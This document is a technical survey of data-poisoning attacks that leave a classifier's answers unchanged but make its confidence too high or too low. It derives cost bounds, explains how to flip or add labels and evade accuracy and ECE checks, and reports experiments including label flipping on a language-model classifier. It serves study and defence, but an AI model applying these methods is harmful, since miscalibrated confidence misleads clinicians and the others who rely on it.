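# Poisoning training data to make a model overconfident or underconfident on unaltered inputs

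## Confidence, calibration and the ways an attacker can reach training

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker changes how a machine-learning model behaves by adding or altering training examples, or by interfering with the training process itself. Most research on poisoning covers attacks that make a model give wrong answers. Less familiar attacks aim to change the probabilities the model assigns to its answers while leaving the answers mostly the same. People and software use these probabilities to decide when to trust an answer, so probabilities that are too high or too low can cause harm even if the model is right as often as before.

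In the clearest demonstrations so far, the attacker controls the training process. Researchers have done far less work on attackers who can only supply data, and results that assume control of training may not hold for them.

### How a score becomes a confidence

A classifier assigns each input to one of C classes. A neural network does this by computing one raw score, or logit, for each class and then passing the scores through the softmax function:

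$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_{k=1}^{C} e^{z_k}}$$

Here z_c is the logit of class c, and the probabilities add up to 1. The model's answer is the class with the largest probability, and its confidence is that probability. With three classes and logits of 3, 1 and 0, softmax gives about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, so the model picks the first class with confidence of about 0.84.

The answer depends only on which logit is largest, and the confidence depends on how far apart the logits are. Doubling all three logits raises the confidence to 0.98 but leaves the answer the same. This makes it possible to change confidence without changing accuracy.

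Whether 0.84 is a good number is a question of calibration, the agreement between confidence and how often the model is right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the usual definition: among all predictions with confidence p, a fraction p should be correct. Of 100 predictions at confidence 0.8, 80 should be right. A model is overconfident where its confidence exceeds the matching accuracy and underconfident where it falls short. (Calibration is a fairly weak demand. A model that attaches 0.80 to every answer and is right 80% of the time meets it perfectly, and is no help at all in telling the good answers from the bad ones.)

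### Measuring the gap

No finite sample can settle whether a model is calibrated at every possible confidence, so the standard measures group predictions into bins of similar confidence. Expected calibration error (ECE) takes the absolute gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin and averages the gaps, weighting each bin B_m by its share of the n predictions:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

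The absolute value removes the direction of the error, so *Temperature Scaling Attack Disrupting Model Confidence in Federated Learning* (Lee, Jin and colleagues, 2026) also reports a signed version without it. In that version, the sum over bins equals mean accuracy minus mean confidence over the whole test set. This signed calibration gap is negative for a model that is overconfident on average and positive for one that is underconfident on average.

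The signed gap can make a model look almost perfectly calibrated when ECE does not, because overconfidence on some predictions can nearly cancel underconfidence on others. Suppose a model makes 1,000 predictions, 600 with confidence 0.95 and accuracy 0.90, and 400 with confidence 0.60 and accuracy 0.65. Each group is off by 0.05, so ECE is 0.05. But overall accuracy is 0.80 and mean confidence is 0.81, so the signed gap is only −0.01.

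A reliability diagram avoids this by plotting accuracy against confidence for each bin. A calibrated model lies on the diagonal. The example would show one point below the diagonal, at 0.95 confidence, and one above it, at 0.60. Guo and colleagues point out that the diagram does not show how many predictions fall in each bin, so a large departure from the diagonal may involve only a few predictions.

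Two other measures do not require bins. The Brier score is the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the truth (1 for the correct class, 0 for the rest), summed over classes and averaged over examples. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct class. NLL penalizes confident mistakes heavily, since the loss is 2.3 when the correct class has probability 0.1 and 4.6 when it has probability 0.01. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) uses both measures to check that its findings do not depend on the choice of ECE. Both also depend on accuracy as well as calibration, so a change in either does not by itself show that confidence has drifted.

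Neural networks are often overconfident even when nobody has tampered with their training data. Guo and colleagues compared a 5-layer network with a 110-layer one on CIFAR-100, a standard set of images in 100 classes. The small network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy, while the large one was more accurate but had confidence well above its accuracy. Their explanation is that once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still lower its training loss by raising its confidence. Overconfidence alone is therefore weak evidence of tampering, and a better test is to compare the model with the same model trained on clean data.

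### How far confidence can move

The definitions set two limits on any attack that keeps accuracy fixed. Confidence cannot exceed 1, so average overconfidence cannot exceed 1 minus accuracy. With C classes, confidence is the largest of C probabilities that sum to 1, so it is at least 1/C, and average underconfidence cannot exceed accuracy minus 1/C. For a model with ten classes and 80% accuracy, the limits are 0.20 for overconfidence and 0.70 for underconfidence.

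As a model becomes more accurate, an attacker has less room to make it overconfident and more room to make it underconfident. At 99% accuracy, an attacker can raise average confidence at most 0.01 above accuracy, but can lower it across nearly the whole range below. An attacker who wants overconfidence can therefore gain the most where the model is often wrong.

These limits hold for the signed gap. ECE can exceed them if confidence moves in opposite directions on right and wrong answers. *Calibration Attacks* (Obadinma, Zhu and Guo, 2024) gives the maximum ECE as 1 − q/K for a model with accuracy q and K classes, reached when every wrong answer has confidence 1 and every right answer has confidence 1/K. For the ten-class model, that is 0.92. To reach this maximum, an attacker must know which answers are wrong, and the paper's procedure uses each input's true label to identify them.

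### Correcting confidence with a temperature

Recalibration means adjusting a trained model's confidence with a separate labelled set, without retraining. *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (2024) describes temperature scaling as arguably the most common way to do this. It divides every logit by one positive number T, the temperature, before softmax. A temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities, and one below 1 sharpens them. With the logits 3, 1 and 0, a temperature of 2 lowers the confidence from 0.84 to 0.63.

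To choose T, the developer keeps the network fixed and searches for the value that gives the lowest NLL (or ECE) on the labelled set. For ordinary overconfident networks, this value is usually above 1. Dividing all logits by T doesn't change their order, so the network's answers stay the same. Guo and colleagues found this one-parameter method surprisingly effective on most of their datasets, assuming that the labelled set and the later test inputs come from the same distribution.

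Temperature scaling has a single parameter, which lowers every confidence when it is above 1 and raises every confidence when it is below 1. In the example with 1,000 predictions, the group at 0.95 must fall and the group at 0.60 must rise, so no single temperature repairs both. Histogram binning could repair both, because it replaces the confidences in each bin with a value fitted to that bin. Temperature scaling is well suited to correcting an attack that shifts all confidences in the same direction, but not one that shifts different groups of inputs in different directions.

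### Why anyone relies on the number

Confidence matters most where a system can abstain by declining to answer or passing the case to a person when its confidence is below a threshold. Guo and colleagues give the example of a diagnostic network that hands control to doctors when its confidence is low, and Lee and colleagues describe patient monitors that send only low-confidence predictions to clinicians.

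Suppose a clinic's software acts on a prediction automatically when its confidence is at least 0.90 and refers the rest to a doctor. Of the 1,000 predictions, the software acts on the 600 with confidence 0.95, and 60 of those are wrong. The doctor sees the other 400, of which 140 are wrong.

If an attacker raises the second group's confidence from 0.60 to 0.92, accuracy is still 80%, but all 1,000 predictions go through automatically, including the 200 errors. If the attacker instead lowers the first group's confidence from 0.95 to 0.85, every case goes to the doctor, and the model was right in 540 of the 600 new referrals. ECE in this second attack stays at 0.05, because the group that was overconfident by 0.05 is now underconfident by the same amount. The signed gap moves from −0.01 to +0.05. A small shift in confidence across a threshold can have more effect than a large shift elsewhere.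 Neither ECE nor the signed gap is safe to use alone.

### What the attacker can reach

The US standards institute NIST (2025) distinguishes data poisoning, in which the attacker controls part of the training data, from model poisoning, in which the attacker controls the model and its parameters. A slightly finer division helps when discussing attacks on confidence.

| Access | What the attacker can change | Kind of attacker |
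|---|---|---|
| Labels | The answers attached to existing training examples | Data-only |
| Inserted examples | New training inputs, with or without a free choice of label | Data-only |
| Recalibration set | The labelled examples that fix the temperature | Data-only, acting after training |
| One participant's share of federated training | Local data, loss, settings and the update sent to the server | Training-procedure, for that share |
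| The whole training run | Data, code, loss, settings and weights | Training-procedure |

An attacker who controls only the data has to work through whatever training code the victim uses, and needs a higher poisoning rate (the fraction of the training data the attacker controls) to influence the model. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) explain in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of poisoning research, that attackers have this opportunity because collecting and labelling data is expensive, so many organisations take it from outside sources they cannot vouch for.

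The recalibration set is a special case and contains little data. If an attacker relabels the model's mistakes in that set to match the model's answers, accuracy on the set becomes 100%, and minimising NLL drives the temperature towards zero and confidence towards 1. Relabelling correct answers as wrong raises the temperature and lowers confidence. Both effects follow from the formula alone, and neither changes the model's answers on clean inputs. The attack could be detected because accuracy on the altered set would no longer match accuracy measured elsewhere.

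In federated learning, many devices or institutions train on their own data and send model updates to a server, which combines them. A malicious participant controls its local training, so it can change the loss or the settings (one published attack changes the training temperature), but its update has to affect the combined model despite the other participants' updates.

Someone who controls the whole training run faces no such dilution. Cinà and colleagues describe outsourced training, in which a customer gives a dataset to an untrusted provider and receives a trained model. The customer can validate the model's accuracy on separate data, but an attack on confidence is designed to pass that check. A model's owner has the same control over training, and may have its own reasons to lower confidence for a chosen group of people.

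### Altered inputs and hidden triggers

Most published work under the name "calibration attack" alters the test input and leaves the model unchanged. Obadinma and colleagues add small, bounded noise to an image to change the model's confidence without changing its predicted class. They tested this on a ResNet, a common image network, with 88.1% accuracy on CIFAR-100. Before the attack, its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.052 and its mean confidence was 0.916. The underconfidence attack raised ECE to 0.540 and lowered mean confidence to 0.465. The overconfidence attack raised mean confidence to 0.996, close to the maximum of 1, but raised ECE to only 0.124.

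On Caltech-101, an easier image set where the network was 96.6% accurate and somewhat underconfident, the overconfidence attack improved ECE from 0.035 to 0.028. Both results follow from the ceiling on overconfidence, which is 1 minus accuracy.

*The Confidence Trap* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a graph, such as accounts linked by transactions. This is also a test-time attack rather than poisoning. Although a node classifier learns from the graph that the attacker edits, in the paper's threat model the edits come after the developers have trained and calibrated the model. The attacker, who knows the model's gradients, adds or removes edges at the target node. On PubMed, a standard citation graph, a temperature-scaled model had an ECE of 0.055 on the clean graph, 0.135 under the underconfidence attack and 0.062 under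 the overconfidence attack. The paper also derives the same ceiling on underconfidence, accuracy minus 1/C.

Poisoning that miscalibrates a model on clean inputs leaves a fault in the model, which an auditor with enough trusted labelled examples can in principle measure. No measurement on clean inputs could reveal an attack that alters only the inputs, because the model itself is unchanged. After temperature scaling, the ResNet tested by Obadinma and colleagues had an ECE of 0.034 on clean CIFAR-100 images and 0.643 on images altered to miscalibrate it as much as possible.

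The other closely related attack is the backdoor, in which the attacker trains the model to respond to a trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of an image, and later adds the trigger to chosen inputs. The model behaves normally on inputs without the trigger. NIST notes that backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that need control of both training and test data. Poisoning aimed at clean inputs needs no access at test time, and it affects everyone who uses the model.

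### Why accuracy checks miss it

Accuracy measures how often the top-ranked class is correct, not how far apart the logits are. The main categories of poisoning are also based on classification errors. Cinà and colleagues divide the field into indiscriminate, targeted and backdoor attacks, and define all three by the misclassifications they cause. Similarly, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most language model tests reward guessing over admitting uncertainty, so a high score is weak evidence of whether a model abstains when it should.

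Lee and colleagues observe that operators typically monitor only accuracy or loss in deployed systems, because checking calibration takes representative labelled data that they rarely have after release. Loss is the more promising of the two because negative log-likelihood (NLL) responds to confidence, but NLL can also rise without any tampering. In one of Guo and colleagues' clean training runs on CIFAR-100, test error fell from 29% to 27% while test NLL rose. An operator who treated every such rise as tampering would have rejected the more accurate classifier.

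## Theory: what poisoned data alone can do to reported probabilities

A data-only attacker cannot touch the loss, so any change in confidence has to come through whatever the victim's loss makes of the data. Most developers train classifiers with cross-entropy, which is another name for the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the previous section. Cross-entropy is a proper scoring rule, meaning that the expected loss is lowest when the reported probability equals the true one. Take one input at which a fraction t of the labels are class 1, and let the model report probability f for that class. The average loss there is

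$$-t\log f-(1-t)\log(1-f)$$

and setting its derivative to zero gives f = t. With unlimited data and a model flexible enough to give each input its own probability, training therefore returns the label frequencies of the training data. If an attacker has altered those frequencies, the model reproduces the altered ones.

### A limit for flexible models

That fact is enough to derive a limit on the attack. The derivation is made here and does not come from a published theorem. In a task with two classes, let clean inputs have density p(x) and let h(x) be the true probability of class 1. A fraction ε of the training set is poison, with input density q(x) and probability r(x) of carrying label 1. Near an input x, clean and poisoned examples occur in the proportions (1−ε)p and εq, so the learned probability is

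$$f(x)=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,p\,h+\varepsilon\,q\,r}{(1-\varepsilon)\,p+\varepsilon\,q}$$

Subtracting h leaves

$$f-h=\frac{\varepsilon\,q}{(1-\varepsilon)\,p+\varepsilon\,q}\,(r-h)$$

The fraction in front is the local share of poison. To get the average shift on clean inputs, multiply by p and integrate. Since r and h differ by at most 1, and the denominator is at least (1−ε)p,

$$\int p\,|f-h|\,dx\;\le\;\int \frac{\varepsilon\,q}{1-\varepsilon}\,dx\;=\;\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}$$

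With 5% poison, the average probability moves by at most about 5.3 percentage points. (The local share of poison is a concave function of q/p, and using this tightens the limit to ε itself. An attacker reaches it by copying clean inputs whose labels are certain and inverting the labels.)

Confidence is the larger of f and 1−f, so it cannot change by more than f does. The same limit applies to expected calibration error (ECE) on clean inputs, because the gap in each bin is an average of differences between h and f.

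An average can hide a lot, though. Suppose 1% of clean inputs belong to some group, and the attacker places poison equal to 1% of the training set entirely on that group. Poison then makes up about half of the group's training examples and can move its probabilities by up to 50 points, while the average over all inputs moves by half a point. (A model's owner can aim at a group more directly, by training the logits to shift in a chosen region.)

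The distortion does not show up if the developer measures calibration on data held out from the same poisoned pool, since the model matches the label frequencies there. Work on ordinary calibration suggests that the problem does not depend on a perfectly flexible model. In *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (2023), Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues point out that real models come from restricted families, which are unlikely to contain the true probabilities. They prove that a model is still calibrated, in a smoothed sense, if no gentle adjustment of its outputs would reduce the loss much, and they consider this condition plausible for well-trained deep networks. The theorem applies to whatever distribution the loss is computed on, so a model that meets the condition on a poisoned training set is calibrated to the poisoned data.

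### Changing labels in each direction

To make a model underconfident, the attacker can flip labels at random. Where the true probability is 0.95, flipping 10% of the labels gives

$$0.9\times0.95+0.1\times0.05=0.86$$

The model still picks the same class and is still right 95% of the time on clean inputs, but its confidence is 0.86. In general, a flip rate ρ turns h into h + ρ(1−2h), which stays on the same side of one half as long as ρ is below one half. Random flipping below that rate therefore doesn't change any of this idealised model's decisions. Ten random flips per 100 examples lower the probability by only 9 points here, because a few of them hit labels that already disagreed with the majority and turn them back. Changing ten majority labels would lower it by 10.

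Random flips cannot raise confidence because they always pull probabilities towards one half, so an attacker seeking overconfidence has to choose which labels to change. At inputs where 80 of every 100 labels are class 1, changing 10 of the 20 minority labels to class 1 raises the learned probability from 0.80 to 0.90, while accuracy on clean inputs stays at 80%. Changing the other 10 raises the probability to 1 and leaves no minority labels to change. The attacker can therefore raise confidence only by as much as the share of labels that disagree with the best answer, which is again the ceiling of 1 minus accuracy.

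The altered labels would also be hard to find by inspection, because each one matches the answer most annotators would have given. The dataset would look cleaner than before to someone checking it for mistakes.

An attacker who can change labels must change about as many to raise the model's reported probability as to lower it by the same amount. An attacker who can only add examples needs many more to raise it. Raising 0.80 to 0.90 takes 100 new majority-labelled examples for every 100 already at the same inputs, because (80+100)/200 is 0.90. Lowering 0.80 to 0.70 takes only about 14 new minority-labelled examples, because 80/114 is about 0.70. Raising the probability takes more examples because the attacker can't remove the existing minority labels and can only dilute them.

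### One weight that sets every confidence

The limit on flexible models relied on each input having its own probability. Real classifiers share parameters across inputs, so an example in one place can change probabilities everywhere. The simplest case is logistic regression with one input x between −R and R, one positive weight w, and no intercept. The model gives class +1 the probability s(wx), where s(t) = 1/(1+e^{−t}) is the sigmoid function. Its decision depends only on the sign of x, so w affects only its confidence. The weight acts as an inverse temperature (a larger w means higher confidence) and is the only parameter an attacker can change.

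For an example with label y, either +1 or −1, the loss is log(1+e^{−ywx}). Gradient descent pushes w upward with a force of

$$y\,x\;s(-y\,w\,x)$$

A mislabelled example at the edge of the input range has yx = −R, so it pulls w down with force R s(wR), which is nearly R when the model is confident there. A correctly labelled example pushes w up with force x s(−wx), which fades as the model becomes more confident in the correct label. If t = wx, this upward force equals t/(1+e^t) divided by w, and it peaks at about 0.278/w near t = 1.28. The most useful example for raising confidence is therefore a correctly labelled one whose label the model currently gives a probability of 0.78.

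The strongest downward force is wR s(wR)/0.278 times the strongest upward force, or about 18 times at wR = 5. This is because cross-entropy loss rises almost in proportion to the logit for a confident mistake, but falls by less and less as the logit grows for a correct answer.

The number of poisoned examples an attacker needs also depends on the clean data, which resist any change. Suppose clean inputs lie only at x = 1 and x = −1, and 80% of labels match the sign of x. Clean training gives w = log 4, about 1.39, and a confidence of 0.80. To raise confidence to 0.90, the attacker needs w = log 9, about 2.20. At that weight, the clean examples pull back with an average force of 0.10 each, and a poisoned example can supply at most 0.278/2.20, or 0.127, so the attacker needs 79 poisoned examples per 100 clean ones. To lower confidence to 0.70, the attacker must overcome the same average force,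 but one mislabelled example at x = 5 supplies 4.9, so about two per 100 are enough.

The same calculation for other targets gives the costs below, all starting from a true probability of 0.80 and all per 100 clean examples.

| Confidence after the attack | Labels to change | Examples to add at the same inputs | Examples to add anywhere up to x = 5 (one-weight model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 10 | 14 | 2 |
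| 0.75 | 5 | 7 | 1 |
| 0.85 | 5 | 33 | 31 |
| 0.90 | 10 | 100 | 79 |
| 0.95 | 15 | 300 | 159 |

The drop in confidence in the top row exceeds the limit derived for flexible models. Two added examples per 100 are about 2% of the training set, so the limit would allow a drop of about 2 points, but confidence falls by 10. In a flexible model, examples at x = 5 would not affect the prediction at x = 1, but in a one-weight model the same weight determines both predictions. How far out the attacker can place inputs therefore matters as much as how many they add.

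Statisticians knew of this asymmetry well before anyone studied it as data poisoning. *The Breakdown Behavior of the Maximum Likelihood Estimator in the Logistic Regression* (Croux, Flandre and Haesbroeck, 2002) examines how outliers affect a logistic regression fitted by minimising cross-entropy. If no line or plane separates the two classes in the clean data, adding any fixed number of outliers can't drive the weights to infinity. But two badly placed outliers per input variable can drive the weights as close to zero as the attacker likes, and at zero the model gives every input the same probability.

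They illustrate this by adding a single point to 39 medical observations. Moving the point far out on the correctly labelled side hardly changed the fit, while moving it far out on the wrong side pushed both weights towards zero. That also reduced the share of correctly classified observations, at worst to close to 50%, so an accuracy check would catch this crude version of the attack. In a model with several weights and an intercept, an outlier can turn the decision boundary as well as shrink the weights. An attacker who wants to keep the model's answers the same therefore has to choose poison that shrinks the weights and intercept in proportion. Croux and colleagues add that weights shrinking to zero are harder to notice than weights growing without limit, because the standard errors become very large only in the second case.

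Replacing examples can have a different effect from adding them. Croux and colleagues cite Christmann's earlier result that an attacker who can replace the observations where the classes overlap can send the weights to infinity, which makes every fitted probability 0 or 1. Relabelling all the minority labels works the same way.

### Aiming at a rescaled copy of the clean model

To change a model's confidence without changing its answers, an attacker could multiply the clean model's weights by a constant and look for poison that makes training produce the scaled model. Model-targeted poisoning is a way to find such poison for any chosen target model. In *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* (Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2020), the attacker knows the clean data and the training procedure, and can add examples with any features and labels. The attacker repeatedly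 trains a model on the clean data plus the poison so far, finds the example on which this model's loss most exceeds the target's, and adds that example to the poison.

For convex losses with suitable regularisation (a penalty on large weights), they prove that the trained model converges to the target. After the attacker adds T examples, the two models' losses differ by at most an amount of order (log T)/T on any possible example. Convergence is faster when the target fits the clean data better. This helps an attacker who wants to change the model's confidence, because a mildly rescaled copy of the clean model fits almost as well as the original.

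The guarantee covers only attainable targets, meaning models that training could produce from some dataset under the same penalty. In logistic regression without an intercept, trained on average loss plus a penalty of (C/2)‖w‖², the penalty pulls the weights toward zero with force C‖w‖, and no example can push them outward with a force greater than 0.278/‖w‖. A model is therefore attainable only if C‖w‖² is at most 0.278. Shrinking the clean model's weights always keeps them within this bound, but enlarging them eventually exceeds it. With C = 0.1, the weights cannot exceed a length of 1.67, and confidence on an input of length 1 cannot exceed 0.84, even if the attacker writes the entire training set.

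Liu and Zhu (2015), in *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners*, had already found the constant 0.278 while studying how many examples a teacher needs to teach a learner a particular model, when the teacher supplies all the data. For regularised logistic regression without an intercept, one example is enough to teach the decision boundary. Teaching the exact weights takes λ‖w‖²/0.2785 examples, rounded up, where λ is the strength of the penalty on the summed loss. With λ = 1, a weight vector of length 2 takes 15 examples, and one of length 4 in the same direction takes 58. Both vectors give the same answers on every input, so nearly all of the examples are needed only to set the model's confidence.

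Suya and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the number of poisoned examples needed to reach any target model. The poison has to make up for the target's worse fit to the clean data compared with any rival model, such as the clean one. The bound is that difference in loss divided by the most that a single example can lower the target's loss relative to the rival's. They could not compute this maximum reliably for logistic regression in general, because finding the example that attains it is a hard optimisation problem. For a rescaled copy of the clean model, the problem has only one variable. Ignoring the penalty, an example's loss is at most 0.19 lower under a copy with doubled weights than under the clean model, wherever the attacker places the example. Under a copy with halved weights, the loss on a mislabelled example to which the clean model gives a logit of 5 is 2.4 lower, and the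 difference grows for mislabelled examples further out.

The attacks in the paper's experiments were designed to lower accuracy, so they show only that the method works in practice. On a census dataset of 15,682 training examples, adding 1,866 examples cut a linear classifier's accuracy on a chosen group from 100% to 0.5%. The computed minimum was 1,667. This is a poisoning rate of almost 11%, and the attacker knew everything about the training.

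### Which targets poison can reach

Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, turned the question round and asked which targets are out of reach at a given poisoning rate, whatever the algorithm. They call a target reachable if some poison makes the average gradient vanish there, so that training has no reason to move away. For least-squares regression with unrestricted inputs and outputs, every target is reachable with any positive amount of poison. For logistic regression, the answer depends on the inner product of the target's weights with the gradient of the clean loss at the target:

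$$\langle w,\,g(\text{clean data};\,w)\rangle$$

If the inner product is negative and inputs are unbounded, any positive amount of poison is enough. If it is positive, the ratio of poisoned to clean examples must be at least the inner product divided by 0.278.

Lu and colleagues do not consider calibration, but their condition applies readily to rescaled copies of the clean model. As the clean weights are scaled up from zero, the clean loss falls until it reaches the clean model, then rises. The inner product is therefore negative for every shrunken copy and positive for every enlarged one. With unbounded inputs, an attacker can produce any degree of underconfidence at any poisoning rate, but overconfidence always requires a minimum rate. For the one-weight model, that minimum is the 79 examples per 100 given in the table.

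Two of their experiments help show how much the threshold limits an attacker. Both measure lost accuracy, because the attacks aimed to reduce it. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of images in ten classes, they chose as a target a corrupted network whose accuracy was 21.7 points lower than the clean one's. The estimated threshold for reaching that target exactly was 1.29 poisoned examples per clean example, but poison equal to only 3% of the clean data lowered accuracy by 13.7 points. An attacker can therefore do substantial damage without reaching the target. Someone attacking confidence seldom needs to match a target exactly either.

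The other experiment varied how large the poisoned inputs could be. Logistic regression on handwritten digits lost about 23 points of accuracy to 3% poison when the attack could use any pixel values, and about 11 points when the poison was clipped to the range of the clean data. A simple check on input range therefore removed about half the effect. The one-weight model would also suggest that limiting the range weakens the attack, but nobody seems to have run the equivalent test on confidence.

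### Where the theory stops

For neural networks, exceeding the threshold of Lu and colleagues is necessary but not sufficient to produce the exact target. Poison above the threshold may still fail, because the features also change during training and the whole gradient has to vanish at once. Even if the gradient vanishes at the target, training may end at another solution. The condition is also looser with more classes. For ten classes, the constant 0.278 becomes about 1.10, so the guaranteed minimum is four times lower. The convergence proof of Suya and colleagues does not apply to deep networks, because the loss of these networks is not convex.

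The threshold may still have some use as a guide. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, computed it for attacks that change a network's answer on one chosen test image, and report that it helps predict which wrong label is easiest to induce. They also found that images the clean model classified correctly throughout training were harder to attack. For some target labels, the average success rate on these images was as low as 47%, compared with 94% for images the model often got wrong. With 1% poison, attacks on pictures of planes succeeded 79% of the time. An attack can change the answer on a single input while the average shift stays small. But these attacks altered training images imperceptibly and left their labels alone, so a theory based on label frequencies explains little about how they work.

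The assumption of unlimited data is the most problematic. In a real training set of images, almost every input occurs once, with one label, so a network can't learn how often each label occurs for a given input. A large network can still fit nearly all of these labels, and Guo and colleagues attribute ordinary overconfidence to this. If the network also memorises flipped labels, the flips need not lower its confidence.

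Random label flips can also make a model more overconfident. Consider an extreme case, a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example and always reports confidence 1. Where the true probability of the majority class is 0.95 and the training set is dense, this classifier is right 90.5% of the time after clean training and 82.4% of the time after random flips of 10% of the training labels. Its signed calibration gap goes from −0.095 to −0.176, so the flips make it more overconfident by 8 points, whereas they would make the idealised flexible model underconfident by 9.

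Deep networks fall somewhere between the two, depending on their size, how long training runs and how strong the regularisation is. The theory doesn't determine which effect is larger, so experiments are needed to find out whether label noise raises or lowers a network's confidence.

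## Experiments in which the attacker supplies only data

Most of the evidence on how label noise changes a network's confidence comes from studies of careless annotation, not attacks. Researchers imitated careless annotation by corrupting training labels at random, then measured calibration on clean test inputs. An attacker who can change labels could do the same, so these studies also test the crudest data-only attack.

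Zhao, Chen and Oymak (2020), in *On the Role of Dataset Quality and Heterogeneity in Model Confidence*, trained one network on CIFAR-100 with clean labels and another after corrupting each label with 30% probability. On test images, the clean network was overconfident, as such networks usually are, and the noisy network was underconfident. They attribute the underconfidence to stopping training before the network had fitted all the noisy labels, and so before the overconfidence that Guo and colleagues described could develop. The noisy network's validation accuracy peaked on the 61st pass through the training data, compared with the 172nd for the clean network.

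Simpler models behave the same way. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) reports that logistic regression on handwritten digits became less confident and less accurate as the share of randomly assigned labels rose.

### When a network learns the wrong labels

Networks tend to learn general patterns first and individual wrong labels later. *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) measures the timing in plain fully connected networks, averaged over ten runs. After five epochs with 20% of labels corrupted, the networks still predicted the original, correct label for 96% of the mislabelled training examples. With 80% corrupted, they did so for 83%. Memorisation of the wrong labels began around epochs 10 to 12 and was half complete by epochs 18 to 23. After 200 epochs, the networks had memorised 96% to 98% of the wrong labels.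 Test accuracy peaked between epochs 3 and 6, before memorisation began.

Confidence is too low during the early phase. *ProSelfLC* (2022) tracks a small and a larger image network at three noise rates and reports that accuracy on the test set was well above confidence until the networks started to fit the noise. More noise made the networks less confident in this phase.

Training for long enough can reverse the result. *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction* (2026) analyses an idealised training set that contains every possible input once, with one noisy label. A network that memorises this set behaves like a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example. Its confidence is 1 on every input, so its ECE equals 1 minus its accuracy.

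When a network is trained for so long that its confidence would reach 1 even on clean data, flipping labels makes it more overconfident only by reducing its accuracy. Anyone who measures accuracy on clean labels will see it fall, so random flips followed by long training are a poor way to make a model overconfident without being noticed. Withholding data has the same drawback. Zhao and colleagues cut CIFAR-100 from 500 training images per class to 50 and got a more overconfident network, mainly because it was less accurate.

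A developer who keeps the version of the network with the best validation accuracy will usually stop before memorisation, and so end up with the underconfident version. This is likely even if the validation labels are noisy. With C classes and a random flip rate ρ, a network with true accuracy A has an expected measured accuracy of

$$\tilde A=(1-\rho)\,A+\frac{\rho}{C-1}\,(1-A)$$

The last term counts wrong answers that happen to match a wrong label. Measured accuracy still rises with true accuracy at any flip rate below (C−1)/C, so selecting a version with noisy validation labels should give roughly the same choice as selecting with clean ones.

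### Flipping a tenth of the labels

Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, report the result closest to a data-only attack on calibration. They studied Laya, a language model with about 395 million parameters. Laya reads a message and a question with named options, such as which department should handle a support ticket, and gives each option a probability. Another language model wrote and labelled 2,818 training examples. Khan and Misri replaced some of the labels with wrong ones, fine-tuned Laya on the examples, and tested it on 1,065 held-out examples whose labels they had not changed.

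The table gives their results in percentage points. Mean confidence is accuracy minus the signed gap.

| Training labels replaced | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Signed gap | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9 | 93.5 | −6.6 | 7.0 |
| 10%, at random | 86.7 | 82.1 | +4.6 | 6.4 |
| 20%, at random | 83.5 | 71.2 | +12.3 | 13.1 |
| 40%, at random | 78.1 | 53.8 | +24.3 | 24.4 |
| 20%, with the most easily confused option | 79.4 | 72.2 | +7.2 | 8.9 |

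With 10% of the labels replaced, confidence fell by about 11 points and accuracy by 0.2 points. The model went from clearly overconfident to clearly underconfident, yet ECE slightly improved, so an auditor who looked only at accuracy and ECE would have found nothing wrong. The noisy model and a clean one gave different answers on 8.1% of the test examples, less than the 9.5% for two clean models trained with different random seeds.

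Accuracy may have fallen more than the table shows. Khan and Misri trained only one model at each noise level, and the 95% interval for the change in accuracy at 10% noise runs from −1.7 to +1.4 points. A simpler classifier based on word counts lost about 3 points with the same corrupted labels. The effect of random flips on accuracy therefore depends on the model, and an attacker may not know in advance which model the victim will train.

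When 20% of the labels were replaced, swapping each for the option that clean models most often confuse with it lowered accuracy by 7.4 points, compared with 3.4 for random replacement. Random replacement also produced more underconfidence, so it would better suit an attacker who wants to lower confidence without changing the model's answers.

The cause of the drop in confidence is unclear. Laya's training program holds back about a tenth of the training examples to fit its temperatures, so the corrupted labels were used in recalibration as well as training. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) explains that wrong labels in a recalibration set change the measured accuracy in each bin but not the model's confidence. By the formula above, a ten-class model that is 87% accurate appears about 78% accurate when 10% of the labels are wrong, so recalibration lowers its confidence.

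A rough calculation suggests that the two causes will be hard to separate. If the noise reduced the clean model's confidence in proportion to the share of labels left intact, mean confidence would be 84.8% in the 10% run, 75.3% in the 20% random run and 56.9% in the 40% run. The measured values are 2 to 4 points lower. A model that learned the corrupted label frequencies would show roughly this pattern, but so would a model that learned the clean frequencies and was then recalibrated on corrupted labels.

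If recalibration caused most of the drop, fitting the temperature on a small set of clean labels would prevent it. If training caused it, the model itself would be underconfident, although clean recalibration might still repair much of the damage. In the 40% run, ECE and the signed gap are almost equal, so nearly all the error is in one direction, and a single temperature can correct that kind of error.

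Training length may also matter. Laya's program uses a loss designed to improve calibration and makes only four passes over the data, which leaves little time for memorisation. In a separate experiment with clean labels, Khan and Misri took a model trained on only 143 examples and gave it as many updates as a model trained on all 2,818. Its ECE rose from 6.7 to 20.6 points, a bigger change than 20% label noise caused. An attacker who controls only data doesn't choose the number of passes, so the same poison could affect two victims quite differently.

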